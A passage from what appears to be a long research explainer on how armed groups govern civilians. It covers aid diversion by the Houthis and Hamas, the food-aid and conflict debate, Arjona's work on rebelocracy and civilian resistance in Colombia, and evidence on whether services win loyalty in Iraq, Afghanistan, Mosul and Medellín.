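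Both sides had a point, since fingerprints make it harder to invent recipients and a government at war has reason to worry about who holds a register of its population. But a list of hungry people is also very valuable to the authority that writes it. An official can reward a family by adding it to the list, without spending his own money, and punish another by leaving it off.

The Houthis also tried to tax the agencies, proposing a 2% levy on aid project budgets. They dropped the idea in February 2020 after donors threatened to reduce aid. In December 2023, the WFP paused general food distribution in Houthi areas because it was short of money and couldn't agree with the authorities on a smaller list of recipients. It wanted to cut the number from 9.5 million to 6.5 million, giving priority to the people most in need.

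The Houthis then turned to detaining aid workers. In June 2024, they seized more than a dozen UN employees and many people from other organisations, and claimed to have broken up an American and Israeli spy network. The UN rejected the accusation. In February 2025, a WFP employee died in Houthi custody. By December 2025, the UN said the Houthis were holding 69 of its staff.

A desire for revenue is a poor explanation for why the Houthis detained aid workers, because the detentions bring in no food or money and can drive away the agencies that supply both. The Houthis may have believed that some of the staff were spies, especially after Israeli air strikes killed their prime minister in August 2025. They can also use the detainees as hostages to bargain with.

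### Hamas and the aid convoys of 2025

Israel blocked all supplies to Gaza from early March to mid-May 2025, arguing among other things that Hamas was stealing aid to fund itself and keep control of the population. Hamas denied this. The UN said it had seen no evidence of large-scale diversion by Hamas.

Israeli officials cited intelligence reports that Hamas had taken as much as a quarter of the aid, to supply its fighters or to sell. They also published footage that they said showed armed Hamas members on aid lorries. But the New York Times reported in July 2025 that, according to senior Israeli military officials, the army had never found proof that Hamas systematically stole from the UN, the largest supplier of aid. The officials said Hamas had stolen from some smaller organisations, which had less control over their deliveries.

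An internal analysis by the US government's aid agency, which Reuters reported the same month, looked at 156 incidents of theft or loss of American-funded supplies between October 2023 and May 2025. It found no reports that Hamas had benefited. The State Department disputed the conclusion and accused aid organisations of covering up corruption. The analysis relied on reports from those organisations, which often couldn't identify the thieves, so it can't rule out Hamas's involvement in every case.

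According to UN figures, hungry crowds or armed gangs took the contents of nearly nine in ten of the lorries the UN collected from Gaza's crossings between mid-May and early August 2025. A stolen lorry was therefore poor evidence against Hamas in particular. The shortage also made each sack of flour more valuable, which gave anyone with a gun more reason to steal it.

Hamas's taxes on commercial goods are much better documented than its taking of aid. After taking control of the trade through tunnels from Egypt, it set up a Tunnel Affairs Commission with its own tax authority. One estimate put its tax income at about $15 million a month in 2016. A Hamas official who taxes a merchant's sugar imports may never take anything from a UN lorry. The evidence from 2025 supports the claim that Hamas took some aid, but not that it systematically captured the UN's supplies.

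### Does food aid prolong wars?

If armed groups can steal or tax aid, then sending food to a country at war might help them keep fighting. This is hard to test by comparing countries that receive a lot of food aid with countries that receive little, because donors send food to places where people are already suffering from war. The countries that receive more aid would have more conflict even if the food did no harm.

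The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian proposed a way around this in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014). The American government used to buy wheat to support farmers' prices, so a large harvest left it with more grain to give away the following year. Harvests vary with the weather, and weather in Kansas has no obvious connection to a civil war in Africa. Nunn and Qian compared conflict after good and bad American harvests, and checked whether the difference was larger in countries that regularly received American food than in countries that rarely did.

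A study of 125 developing countries from 1971 to 2006 found that more food aid made civil conflict more common and longer-lasting, mainly in countries that had recently been at war. The aid did not clearly cause new civil wars. We would expect this pattern if fighters who already had guns and roadblocks were taking food from the aid convoys.

In their 2017 paper *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett challenged the method. American wheat production rose for years and later declined, and so did conflict among the regular recipients of food aid. Two things that rise and fall at around the same time will appear connected even if neither affects the other.

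Suppose a country receives American wheat every year and has a civil war in the 1980s, when harvests are large. The war ends in the 1990s because a superpower stops arming one side, and harvests happen to be smaller by then. Nunn and Qian allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year. But if the end of the Cold War affected regular recipients more than other countries, they could have mistaken its effect for that of wheat.

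Christian and Barrett tested this by randomly shuffling the food aid data, which should have removed any real effect, and by running simulations in which they chose the true effect themselves. The method still tended to find that aid increased conflict, even in simulations where they had set aid to have no effect or to reduce conflict. So we can't tell from Nunn and Qian's result whether food aid prolongs wars, though it may still do harm.

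The best remaining evidence comes from particular places. It shows that armed groups there profit from aid, but not whether they would have stopped fighting without it. Al-Shabaab raises over $100 million a year from lorries, shops and imports, so a few thousand dollars from an aid agency probably makes little difference to its war, while the agency's food could keep a village alive. The money may matter more to a smaller group with nothing else to tax.

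In *New Chapter, Same Stalemate*, a 2026 report reposted by Saxafi Media, the International Crisis Group, which studies how to end wars, recommends sending more aid into al-Shabaab's territory. It wants Somalia's government to encourage agencies to work there to ease civilians' hardship. Al-Shabaab might tax some of this aid and take credit for the rest. But it already collects zakat from people there and taxes their crops and road travel, and keeping food out would leave them with less to eat without lowering those taxes.

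## What decides how far armed rule reaches, and what can civilians do?

FARC controlled two villages less than two kilometres apart in Viotá, in the Colombian Andes, for about twelve years. In one, the guerrillas settled every quarrel, told people when to go home at night and managed divorces and inheritances. In the other, people had to obey some FARC rules, such as not talking to the army, but peasant leaders still judged disputes and ran village meetings. "They didn't rule us," one leader said. Arjona's *Rebelocracy* calls the villages Librea and Zama to protect the people she interviewed.

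The same guerrillas controlled both places, so their ideology and their income can't explain the difference. Arjona attributes the difference to how long a group expects to stay and what it finds when it arrives.

### From disorder to rebelocracy

Arjona classifies a village first by whether the armed group and the residents have a bargain, meaning that each side has duties to the other and knows what they are. The bargain can be unwritten, and residents may have accepted it at gunpoint. Without a bargain, the result is disorder. The group may still control people tightly, but residents can't predict what its gunmen will do.

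Bargains differ in how much they cover. In an aliocracy, the armed group handles security and collects payments, and leaves everything else to mayors, elders or village councils. In a rebelocracy, it also makes rules about matters such as trade, elections or family life.

A bargain between an armed group and civilians depends mainly on the group's time horizon. Like Olson's bandit, the group gains from restraint only if it expects to stay. Arjona argues that a rival fighting for the same ground shortens a group's horizon, and some peace negotiations can do so too. Poor discipline also undermines a bargain, because civilians have little reason to trust a commander's promises if his men ignore them.

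A group that plans to stay prefers a rebelocracy because it brings more information, money and recruits. It accepts less control where the village has institutions that most people consider rightful and obey. People there want to keep those institutions and are used to acting together, so they can credibly threaten to disobey all at once. A council that people respect but ignore, or obey but resent, gives them much less bargaining power.

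### The evidence from Colombia

Few villages keep written records of guerrilla rule, so *Wartime Institutions* (Arjona, 2014) relies on residents' memories, collected in 2010 and 2012. In each community, a group of residents drew up a timeline of local events and agreed on how the rules had changed. The groups almost always included a teacher, a local leader, a merchant and an elderly person. Researchers then interviewed each participant separately.

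*Civilian Resistance to Rebel Governance* (Arjona 2014) covers a random sample of 38 communities. Some had lived with several armed groups, which made 106 pairings of a community with a group. The groups included guerrillas and paramilitaries, the private armies that fought the guerrillas. Each year that a group spent in a community counts as a separate case. Almost 50% of these cases were rebelocracies and about 30% were aliocracies. In the remaining 20%, the group made no rules for civilians, often because it was busy fighting a rival. *Rebelocracy* draws on a larger set of 74 communities.

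Armed groups collected money, food or goods in about 90% of cases of aliocracy, where villagers kept their autonomy, compared with 98% of cases of rebelocracy, where the groups ruled broadly. Under rebelocracy, groups set up their own system of justice in 90% of cases but provided or regulated public goods in only 60%, often by telling the mayor how to spend public money. The Taliban likewise gave courts priority over schools and clinics.

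Arjona also tested whether broad and narrow rule are distinct. She scored each case on public goods, the economy, justice, politics and private conduct, and used a statistical method to sort the cases into two clusters. One cluster scored high in all five areas and the other low in all five. The method would have produced two clusters from almost any data, so the result doesn't rule out cases in between. But it does suggest that a group that interferes in one part of village life usually interferes in the others.

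Only 29% of the sampled communities had good institutions. The similar 30% figure for aliocracy is weak evidence that the two are linked, because it is a share of the years an armed group was present, not of communities. Close comparisons like the one in Viotá are more persuasive. *Institutions, Civilian Resistance, and Wartime Social Order* (Arjona 2016) traces how armed rule developed in three villages in central Colombia and argues that a group widens its rule until civilians push back.

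The comparison covers only three villages, and memory could bias it. People whose village held out against FARC may remember their old leaders as stronger than they were. Shesterinina (2018), in *Book Review*, adds that the theory assumes rebels can judge in advance how much resistance they will meet. She also asks how much indiscipline it takes for order to collapse, which the theory leaves open.

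### Deals between rebels and the state

*States, Insurgents, and Wartime Political Orders* (Staniland, 2012) distinguishes six types of wartime order by how the state and the armed group divide territory and how much they cooperate.

| Cooperation between state and rebels | Each side holds its own territory | Both operate in the same places |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Shared sovereignty | Collusion |
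| Limited to leaving each other alone | Spheres of influence | Tacit coexistence |
| None | Clashing monopolies | Guerrilla disorder |

Staniland designed the scheme for insurgents, but parts of it also fit criminal groups. For example, the relationship between São Paulo's police and the PCC looks much like tacit coexistence.

Relations between a state and an armed group can change several times during a conflict. *Armed Politics and the Study of Intrastate Conflict* (Staniland, 2017) follows five groups in Nagaland, in north-east India, over six decades, classifying their relations with the state as alliance, limited cooperation or military hostilities. Military strength alone doesn't explain which groups a government fights, since some governments crush tiny groups while tolerating much more powerful ones. In later work, described in *Paul Staniland* (Putz, 2022), Staniland argues that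 a major reason is how threatening the government finds a group's ideology.

Librea and Zama, two villages in Viotá, would probably fall in the same box of Staniland's table, because FARC was fighting the same state in both. The table would not show that FARC decided land disputes in one village while peasant leaders decided them in the other.

Arjona's scheme does show this, but it gives little information about whom the army was working with. In a 2008 article that Arjona cites, the newspaper El Tiempo reported the dismissal of an army captain over an alliance with paramilitaries in a massacre in Viotá. Knowing that Zama's leaders had kept FARC out of their meetings would not have warned anyone of that danger.

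### Leaving, keeping quiet and hedging

Civilians' possible responses to armed rule carry very different risks of punishment. Fleeing is usually the least likely to provoke the group, though a family that flees may lose its land and income. The ICRC found that few people in the contested areas it studied in Cameroon, Iraq and the Philippines were able or willing to leave altogether. Even those who fled violence preferred to stay near their homes, and others lacked the money or contacts to go farther.

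Staying can also cause lasting problems. One Iraqi woman spent years unable to get birth certificates for children born under the Islamic State, because the births had to be registered in her husband's name and he was missing.

People who stay often resist in ways the group won't notice. A shopkeeper may close early to avoid serving a fighter, or a teenager may break the curfew when nobody is watching. Arjona calls opposition to particular demands "partial resistance" and found it almost everywhere, since no group can watch everyone all the time. But the group can get neighbours to watch each other. A woman in north-west Cameroon told the ICRC that jealous people could report her, and that "there are many informants".

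Hedging means doing enough for each side to be safe whichever one wins. A farmer might sell food to the rebels, attend the mayor's meetings, and tell neither side what he has seen of the other. This is easier when the rulers tolerate each other. In Arjona's data, two or more non-state armed groups were present in 20% of the years studied. They fought each other in about a third of those cases and coexisted under some kind of deal in the rest.

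Once rival rulers start fighting, each is more likely to treat a favour to the other as treason. People in the ICRC's study feared being branded as collaborators. Hedging is therefore most dangerous when people are least sure who will win, which is also when they have most reason to hedge.

### Bargaining with a commander

Bargaining is riskier because someone has to tell an armed man that he is wrong. In part of Caquetá, a FARC stronghold in southern Colombia, the guerrillas were killing young drug addicts. A local leader told them that addicts were ill and needed care, just as people with malaria did. The guerrillas then began expelling addicts from the area instead of killing them. Residents also negotiated a beer tax that paid schoolteachers' salaries.

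The leader never questioned FARC's right to rule. Arjona found that people had to learn which complaints the guerrillas would tolerate, and that it was hard to speak up just after an execution. FARC had reason to listen because it needed some voluntary help, and people it abused might turn to its enemies.

Communities with strong institutions could ask for more. In Medio Atrato, in western Colombia, an Afro-Colombian council presented the local FARC commander with statutes that declared the community neutral and barred all armed men, including soldiers, from its houses and school. The council also asked the guerrillas not to start romances with local women. FARC accepted these rules.

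An Indigenous community in Puerto Gaitán, in eastern Colombia, kept paramilitaries out of its affairs for more than 15 years by refusing their help as well as their orders. The local commander promised to respect its autonomy, then offered it weapons for its defence and help setting up a cooperative. The community turned him down because, its governor said, it would have lost its independence by accepting.

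Oliver Kaplan's *Protecting Civilians in Civil War* (2013) examines a peasant association on Colombia's Carare river. When an armed group accused someone of helping its enemies, the association investigated the accusation and could vouch for the person if they were innocent. This also helped the armed group, since killing the wrong person would make it enemies without removing an informer.

### Organised refusal

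People sometimes reject a single project, as residents near Tyre reportedly did when Hezbollah's lender tried to open a branch there. They much more rarely reject an armed group's rule altogether, which Arjona calls full resistance. She argues that groups often expect such resistance and settle for an aliocracy, so open confrontation tends to happen only when they misjudge a community or badly want its territory.

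Toribío, an Indigenous community in south-western Colombia, is her main example. FARC arrived in the early 1980s and tried to regulate much of local life, but most residents still regarded their own council as the authority. They ignored many of FARC's rules, and those rules eventually disappeared.

In 2004 a FARC commander stopped Toribío's mayor, Arquímedes Vitonás, and asked why he hadn't obeyed an order for all mayors to resign. Vitonás replied that he obeyed the community that had elected him, and the commander kidnapped him. About 400 members of the Indigenous Guard, an unarmed volunteer force, searched the mountains until they found the guerrillas. The guards, carrying only ceremonial canes, surrounded the guerrillas and demanded the mayor's release, and FARC let him go.

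The guards were brave, but their numbers and organisation made the rescue possible. Suppose a commander is willing to kill ten people to keep a prisoner, but no more, because a larger massacre would bring in the army and turn the public against him. Each person's risk of dying is up to 50% if 20 people confront him, but at most 2.5% if 400 do. Someone willing to accept a 5% risk should therefore go only if she expects at least 200 people to be there.

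People in two villages could be equally brave and still behave differently because they expect different things of their neighbours. Those who have spent years running a council together have good reason to expect others to turn up. In a village of recent migrants, each person may stay at home because she thinks the others will.

Civilians also have to want to refuse rebel rule. *The Supply and Demand of Rebel Governance* (Florea and Malejacq, 2024) argues that demand for rebel rule depends on how civilians see the state and on how well the rebels fit civilians' values and identity. Many of the migrants in Caquetá shared FARC's ideology and had no other authority to turn to, so their lack of organisation only partly explains why they didn't try to drive FARC out.

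Other research also suggests that organisation matters. Inkstick's *The Limits of Non Violence Part II* describes work by Sebastian van Baalen, who found that rebels respond more to civilians where effective local elites can threaten them with civil resistance. The ICRC found that communities able to act collectively were consistently safer, though communities that are already fairly safe may also find it easier to organise.

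The ICRC's finding covers communities that kept old forms of cooperation and those that created new ones during the conflict. In English-speaking Cameroon, some chiefs had lost influence because people thought they were too close to the state or self-interested. Other people had gained influence, including a woman who ran a savings group for displaced families and a former teacher whose pupils had joined the armed groups. A village's prewar institutions may therefore be a poor guide to whom its people will follow later.

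### Taking up arms

Armed defence is usually the most dangerous choice, because it gives the group a military reason to attack. In 2011, residents of Cherán, an Indigenous Purépecha town in the Mexican state of Michoacán, drove out loggers linked to organised crime. They also expelled the police and political parties, and set up barricades and armed patrols. Neighbours gathered at bonfires on street corners to keep watch and make decisions, and the town later chose its own governing council.

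Civilians who take up arms also become a new armed group that someone has to control. Peasants set up a few of Colombia's paramilitary groups to defend themselves, but landowners, cattle ranchers and drug traffickers formed most of them. Arjona found that the paramilitaries went on to rule communities in much the same way as the guerrillas they fought. Cherán's patrols answered to the town, which gave residents some protection against the patrols coming to rule them.

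### When refusal fails

An armed group can take over a divided community more easily because it can find allies inside it. Around 1990, a new FARC commander in Caño Mochuelo, in eastern Colombia, sought allies inside an Indigenous community after threats had failed to give him more control over it. The community's leaders noticed and removed his allies from local political organisations, and FARC went back to respecting the community's autonomy. A village already split by religion or an old land quarrel might not have agreed on whom to remove.

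Refusal is also less likely to work when the group has a weak hold on the area, because a commander who expects to lose the area soon has little reason to bargain. A strategic location can make even a strong group less tolerant of refusal. As FARC fought harder for the mountains around Toribío, it attacked the town more often, though residents kept resisting.

The threat of mass disobedience also works only if the group cares about the consequences of a massacre. After a FARC attack killed 119 civilians in Chocó in 2002, the unit responsible publicly expressed regret. A group that uses atrocities to frighten people might be harder to deter. *Confronting the Caliphate* (2019) found almost no empirical research on civil resistance to jihadist groups that run their own states, so it is unclear how far the lessons from Colombia apply to them.

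Arjona wrote in 2014 that researchers did not yet know, even for Colombia, whether communities that resist an armed group's rule suffer more or less violence.

Neutrality can fail when a second group arrives, because a promise from one commander doesn't bind his enemies. Medio Atrato's agreement with FARC lasted only until other armed groups came. Juan Masullo's *The Power of Staying Put* (2015) studies villagers who faced several sides at once. In 1997, people in San José de Apartadó, in north-western Colombia, declared themselves a peace community and refused to help the guerrillas, the paramilitaries or the army. Armed men from all sides killed members over the following years. In 2005, paramilitaries working with soldiers killed eight people there, including one of the community's leaders and several children.

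## Do services win loyalty?

Few communities under armed rule openly reject it, so a commander who also runs the local clinic could easily be wrong to conclude that the residents are loyal. A researcher who tried to check would face three difficulties.

Residents have good reason to hide their views from interviewers. A farmer who says he hates the rebels doesn't know who else will see his answer. If government soldiers control the area that week, he may hide his sympathy for the rebels instead.

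Armed groups also choose whom to serve. Hezbollah supports the families of its dead fighters, and those families would probably back it more than other Lebanese do even if it paid them nothing.

Services and control also tend to arrive together. A group that has just driven its rivals out of a town can open a court there, and it can also start shooting informers. If residents then stop talking to the army, either the court or the shootings could be the reason.

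### Asking people who are afraid to answer

A list experiment lets people reveal support for an armed group without admitting to it. The interviewer reads out several statements and asks only how many are true. Suppose 1,000 people are split at random into two groups of 500. The first group hears four harmless statements, such as "I own a radio", and on average says that 1.8 are true. The second hears the same four and also "I would hide a rebel from the army", and its average is 2.1. The groups differ only by chance and by the added statement, so the extra 0.3 suggests that about 30% would hide a rebel. Only people who answer "five" reveal that they personally would.

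This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of error of about three points, but many might lie.

An endorsement experiment hides the question further. Suppose half the respondents rate a plan for prison reform at 3.4 out of 5. The other half hear that the rebels support the same plan, and rate it at 3.1. The rebels are probably unpopular, since their name made the plan less attractive. But the drop of 0.3 doesn't show how many people dislike them. Three people in ten may have lowered their rating by one point, or one in ten by three points. Some may have guessed that a plan the rebels like has a catch.

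Even honest answers wouldn't show that services caused the support. To show that, a researcher needs to compare people who received a service with similar people who didn't.

### Four routes from a clinic to power

Suppose rebels run the only free clinic in a district and then have to close it. Whether people keep cooperating with them depends on why they were cooperating before.

Some may have felt gratitude. A mother whose child recovered at the clinic might warn the rebels about a raid in return. Gratitude should mostly affect patients and their relatives. It might last a while after the clinic closes, but it would probably fade, and no new patients would replace the ones who forgot.

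A group that runs a clinic can gain a reputation for competence even among people who have never been inside it. In Brooke's telephone experiment, just hearing about the Muslim Brotherhood's hospitals made people slightly more willing to vote for the Brotherhood. A group's reputation could survive its clinic closing if residents blamed an air strike, but probably not if they thought a commander had stolen the medicine money.

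Residents may also withhold information from the army because they will need treatment in the future and expect the rebels' clinic to close if the army wins. Once the clinic has closed, they have less reason to keep quiet, so the army should soon receive more tips, even from former patients who remember the doctors fondly.

People who depend on the rebels' clinic put up with the rebels because they have nowhere else to go. If it closes, they will look for another provider and may not care who it is. Even if it stays open, the rebels could lose this hold on them if the state opened a good clinic nearby. People who depend on the clinic often also keep quiet about the rebels, since patients with no other clinic have the most to lose by informing.

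### Paying for information in Iraq

The most detailed test of the information route, *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011), examines services on the government's side of the war in Iraq, where American officers paid for small projects such as rubbish collection. Its model assumes that some residents know who the insurgents are, and that soldiers can stop an attack if somebody tells them about it.

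In the model, the government chooses how much to spend on services and soldiers, while the rebels choose how much violence to attempt. The community then informs if g + v is greater than n, where g is the value of the government's services, v is the harm residents suffer from rebel violence, and n is how strongly they prefer rebel rule. The government doesn't know n in advance.

Suppose services are worth 2 units to a village, violence does it 3 units of harm, and n is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The village informs if n is below 5, the sum of the two, so the chance that it informs is 50%. If the government doubles the value of its services to 4, that chance rises to 70%. If soldiers win control half the time when they have information and never without it, their chance of controlling the village rises from 25% to 35%. The villagers' affection for the government hasn't changed,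 since n is the same as before.

The argument holds only if residents would lose the services when the rebels took over. A paved road stays whoever wins, so it gives people little reason to inform on the rebels. Many officers seem to have understood this. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt one if local support for the government's opponents increased.

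Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008, using records of 168,730 attacks on American-led and Iraqi forces and about $3.1 billion of spending on nearly 30,000 projects. When they compared each district with itself over time and allowed for its existing trend, each extra dollar per resident went with about one fewer attack per 100,000 people in the same half-year. Without those adjustments, each extra dollar went with about two more attacks, but officers were spending more in places where they expected trouble.

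The result came from 2007 and 2008, when an extra dollar per resident went with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people every half-year. Spending had no clear effect from 2004 to 2006. Over the whole period, the average was 58.6 attacks per 100,000 people every half-year. At the 2007–2008 rate, offsetting that average would have taken about $37 per person every half-year, more than three times what the programmes spent.

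Berman and colleagues think the projects worked better from 2007 because American troops had moved from large bases into neighbourhoods, where they could learn what residents wanted. Projects costing $50,000 or less, which local units could approve more easily, reduced violence about five times as much per dollar. The other 90% or so of American reconstruction money had no such effect.

Extra troops also arrived in 2007 and could have reduced the violence. Most went to Baghdad and the area around it, but the result held when Berman and colleagues left out Baghdad's nine districts, and when they left out every district that received extra troops. This makes the troops a less likely explanation, but officers still chose where to spend the money, which could have affected the result.

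A larger weakness is that the study counted attacks and had no data on tips. Berman and colleagues accept that services might reduce violence in other ways, for example by settling grievances or winning over local leaders. They have some evidence against the idea that jobs kept young men out of the insurgency, since districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks. The attack records can also mislead. In Baghdad in 2006, gunmen attacked rubbish trucks that an American battalion was paying for, and the army logged the attacks as usual. The battalion commander later learned that the owner of a rival rubbish company had sent the gunmen.

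The study doesn't test what happens when a service ends, either. Its estimate assumes that a spending cut raises attacks by as much as an equal increase lowers them. If gratitude outlasted the money, attacks would rise more slowly after a cut than they had fallen after an increase, but a single average wouldn't show the difference.

In an extended version of the model, rebels can also provide services, which has the same effect as making residents more favourable to rebel rule. In principle, a rebel clinic can make residents less likely to give the government tips about rebels, just as a government clinic can make them more likely to. But Berman and colleagues had no measure of rebel services in Iraq, so this part of the theory remains untested there.

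### Blame and gratitude in Afghanistan

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used endorsement experiments in 204 Afghan villages to study how people's views changed after one side had harmed them. The villages were in five mostly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban insurgency was strongest. People harmed by ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force, supported it less and supported the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF.

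If people forgive their own side more readily than outsiders, they may also give it more credit for helping them. A villager might credit the Taliban for a good school inspector but distrust a foreign army that builds a better school. This is only an inference, because the experiment concerned harm, and people may judge help differently. A villager beaten by the Taliban may also have disliked them for it but seen no sign that ISAF could protect him.

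The study randomly assigned who heard an endorsement, which made its measure of support more trustworthy. But harm by the soldiers or the Taliban was not randomly assigned, so villages where ISAF fought hardest may have already favoured the Taliban. This could explain some of the pattern.

A later trial randomised the help itself. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) gave vocational training, cash or both to some of 2,597 young people in Kandahar whom they considered at risk. They report that training improved livelihoods only modestly and had little effect on which side people supported. Cash did not raise incomes and produced a boom followed by a bust.

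The trial is fairly strong evidence that gratitude alone doesn't win loyalty, since people who got training had reason to be grateful and mostly didn't change sides. But a training course soon ends, whereas people may need a court or clinic for years. The course also came from outside the insurgency, and one run by the Taliban might have had a different effect. *Hearts and Minds Cannot Be Bought* is similarly pessimistic, describing reconstruction in Afghanistan as "ineffective" in its subtitle.

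The Iraqi and Afghan results can both be right. A shopkeeper may report a bomb to protect a new water pump and still dislike the soldiers who paid for the pump. Attacks would then fall without any change in the support measured by surveys.

Governing and providing services have not always won armed groups loyalty either. In Medellín, more gang rule did not, on average, make residents see the gangs as more legitimate. Stallman notes that the Communist Party of the Philippines set up farm collectives and provided other local services but struggled to build a reliable base among civilians, partly because it concentrated on workers at the expense of its rural supporters. People may feel little gratitude for a service if they think the group providing it serves someone else's interests.

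### Why people stayed in Mosul

The Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and ruled it for more than three years by one count. Residents could compare its government with Iraq's, and some could still leave. *Competitive Governance and Displacement Decisions Under Rebel Rule* (Revkin 2021) uses interviews and a household survey to compare people who stayed with people who left. An earlier version, *To Stay or to Leave?*, reports a survey of 1,400 residents.

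People who thought government had improved under the Islamic State were more likely to stay than those who saw no change or a decline. Inkstick reports that stayers were also more likely to consider the group's taxes and services fairer than the Iraqi state's. A school administrator who stayed told Revkin that in the first six months, "Mosul was the cleanest I had ever seen it".

Many of those who eventually left had also waited to see what the new rulers would be like. Most left after the start of 2015, at least six months after the fighters arrived. This suggests that people judged the group by what it did in the city as well as by its reputation.

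Part of what they liked was that the Iraqi army was gone. The New York Review of Books published an account of interviews with about eighty young Sunni Arab men in camps near Mosul after the city's recapture. Those who had lived under the Islamic State said nearly all Sunni Arabs in the region had welcomed it at first. One recalled that Iraqi soldiers used to humiliate people at checkpoints and take money to let them pass. For him, the most valuable thing the group did may have been to remove a government that treated him badly, a service that took almost no resources to maintain.

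Revkin's comparison is descriptive, and she stresses that money, family, information, fear and ideology all influenced who left. Suppose a merchant has enough savings to leave and also has the most to lose from new taxes. His poorer neighbour can't afford to leave, and may have noticed mainly that the streets were cleaner. The merchant leaves and complains about the government, while the neighbour stays and praises it. They would fit Revkin's pattern even if money alone decided who left.

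The survey also relied on people's memories. Someone who stayed through three years of Islamic State rule might remember its early months more kindly to explain to himself why he stayed. He might also play down his approval, since praising the group after its defeat could get him into trouble. We can't tell which bias was larger.

Polling during the occupation shows that people could see improvements without liking the group responsible. The pollster Munqith Dagher told the Washington Institute that 55% of respondents in Mosul said their lives were better than a year and a half earlier, up from 21% in a previous survey. Yet most people he polled in areas under the Islamic State said they disliked it. Dagher was confident that they gave their true opinions, but he didn't claim the results were fully accurate.

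Other accounts from Mosul were gloomier. More than a year after the city's capture, Revkin wrote that residents were becoming more critical and that some called it "a big prison". People may stay in a place they resent, so staying is weak evidence of loyalty, especially once leaving has become dangerous.

Some of those who stayed also disobeyed. Almendron's *How ordinary Iraqis resisted the Islamic State* describes a survey in which residents reported refusing to pay taxes, avoiding the group's courts or withdrawing from its schools. Only 6% said they had joined a public demonstration. People had reason to exaggerate their resistance after the group lost, but it is plausible that quiet resistance was more common than public protest, because keeping a child home from school is less risky than marching in the street.

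### Rebels who serve everyone

Some rebels provide services to anyone in their territory, not only to supporters and people they could win over. This suggests that they want more than local loyalty. Stewart (2018), in *Civil War as State-Making*, gives the Karen National Union in Myanmar and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front as examples. She argues that rebels who want their own country provide services this widely to show people at home and abroad that they can run one. Her comparison of many rebel groups supports the argument.

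Services may also improve a rebel group's reputation abroad. Flynn and Stewart (2018) ran experiments in the United States and Britain on how people react when secessionists kill civilians. They concluded that the killings lose a group less public support if it provides social services. A clinic could therefore help a rebel group's reputation in London even if it won no loyalty from its patients. This is a form of the reputation route, but the people it persuades neither live under the group nor depend on it.

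Services can also lose rebels support at home. Stewart argues in her later book, *Governing for Revolution*, that some rebels take on costly projects that can endanger their own members during a war. They are copying a model that the Chinese Communist Party developed in its civil war and then promoted abroad. Thomas (2022), introducing a discussion of the book, explains that the most intrusive projects change the existing order most and can hurt the rebels politically. A rebel school for girls, for example, might please some families but turn a village's most powerful men against the rebels.

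Loyle and colleagues likewise warn that governing can damage a group's legitimacy as well as increase it. Rebels may accept this risk because they have other reasons to govern. Florea and Malejacq list four: to extract resources, outbid rivals, gain international legitimacy and support, and strengthen their hand in negotiations. A group could achieve most of these without making anybody willing to go to prison for the group. So rebels' continued spending on a service is poor evidence that it produces loyalty.

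### Obeying, approving and taking risks

It is easy to see that people obey an armed group that provides services, but hard to tell whether they obey because of the services or because the group has guns. When Afghans turned away from state courts after Taliban courts arrived, some probably did so because they needed rulings that someone would enforce, and others because they were afraid.

Providing services usually has little effect on stated approval, if any, as with the Taliban's courts and the Brotherhood's hospitals. Services might change people's opinions by building the provider's reputation or by earning gratitude. The evidence is stronger for reputation, because Brooke's experiment supports it, while the Kandahar trial found little sign of gratitude.

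The evidence is weakest for acts that involve risk or sacrifice, which loyalty requires. None of these studies observed whether people who had received a service were more likely to hide a fighter or to refuse a reward for informing. Berman and colleagues come closest, but they had to infer what residents told soldiers from the number of attacks, and the services they studied came from the government.

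Even if services make villagers less likely to inform, they might not protect an armed group very well, because one informer is enough to give a fighter away. Suppose 200 villagers know where a commander sleeps, and each has a 1% chance of telling the army, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is 87%. If a clinic halved each villager's chance of informing, the commander would still face a 63% risk. If only 20 people knew, the clinic would cut his risk from 18% to about 10%. He might gain more by telling fewer people where he sleeps than by opening a second clinic.

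## Can a state take territory back from a group that provides services?

A government can drive out an armed group without taking over any of its work. Soldiers might expel the gang that settled quarrels on a street, for example, and leave the neighbours with no court to hear their disputes. A government can also offer a replacement service without removing the group. A city could open a good mediation office on that street while the gang went on selling drugs and beating thieves. Egypt did both in the Muslim Brotherhood's hospitals, where it removed the Brotherhood and put new managers in charge of the same doctors. Gangs and rebels rarely leave behind an institution that a ministry can take over so easily.

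### Competing with the gangs of Medellín

In 2018 Medellín's city government tried to win residents over by serving them better. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials picked 80 small areas, each with 1,000 to 3,000 residents and a local combo. The researchers sorted the areas into similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive extra attention for 20 months, with no change in policing.

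Each of the 40 chosen areas got its own full-time city worker, who passed complaints to a special task force, trained local leaders to settle disputes and told residents which office could help them. Medellín normally has one such worker for about 540 blocks, but these areas had one for every nine blocks. The areas also held two meetings a year with city officials, while a whole comuna of about 150,000 people usually holds one. By a rough estimate, the city's attention to these areas rose at least tenfold, at a cost of about $27,500 per area.

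On average, residents were only about 8% more likely to report seeing city staff, and they didn't clearly trust the state more or think it dealt better with crime and disputes.

The results depended on how strong the state had been beforehand. To measure this, the researchers asked roughly three local leaders in each area whether the state or the combo handled problems such as theft and noise. Where the state had been stronger, the programme improved residents' opinion of it by roughly 10%. Emergency calls about fights and other disorder also fell by 63 per area, where the average without the programme was 136 calls. Where the combo had been stronger, residents noticed no improvement and thought slightly less of the state, though that drop could be due to chance.

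Blattman and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people with the worst services seemed to have the most to gain. The city apparently broke more of its promises in those areas, where the programme's workers reported such failures twice as often as workers elsewhere. One worker gathered more than 60 residents for a meeting, and nobody from the city came. A resident who was promised a repaired playground and never got it has more reason to be annoyed than one who was promised nothing.

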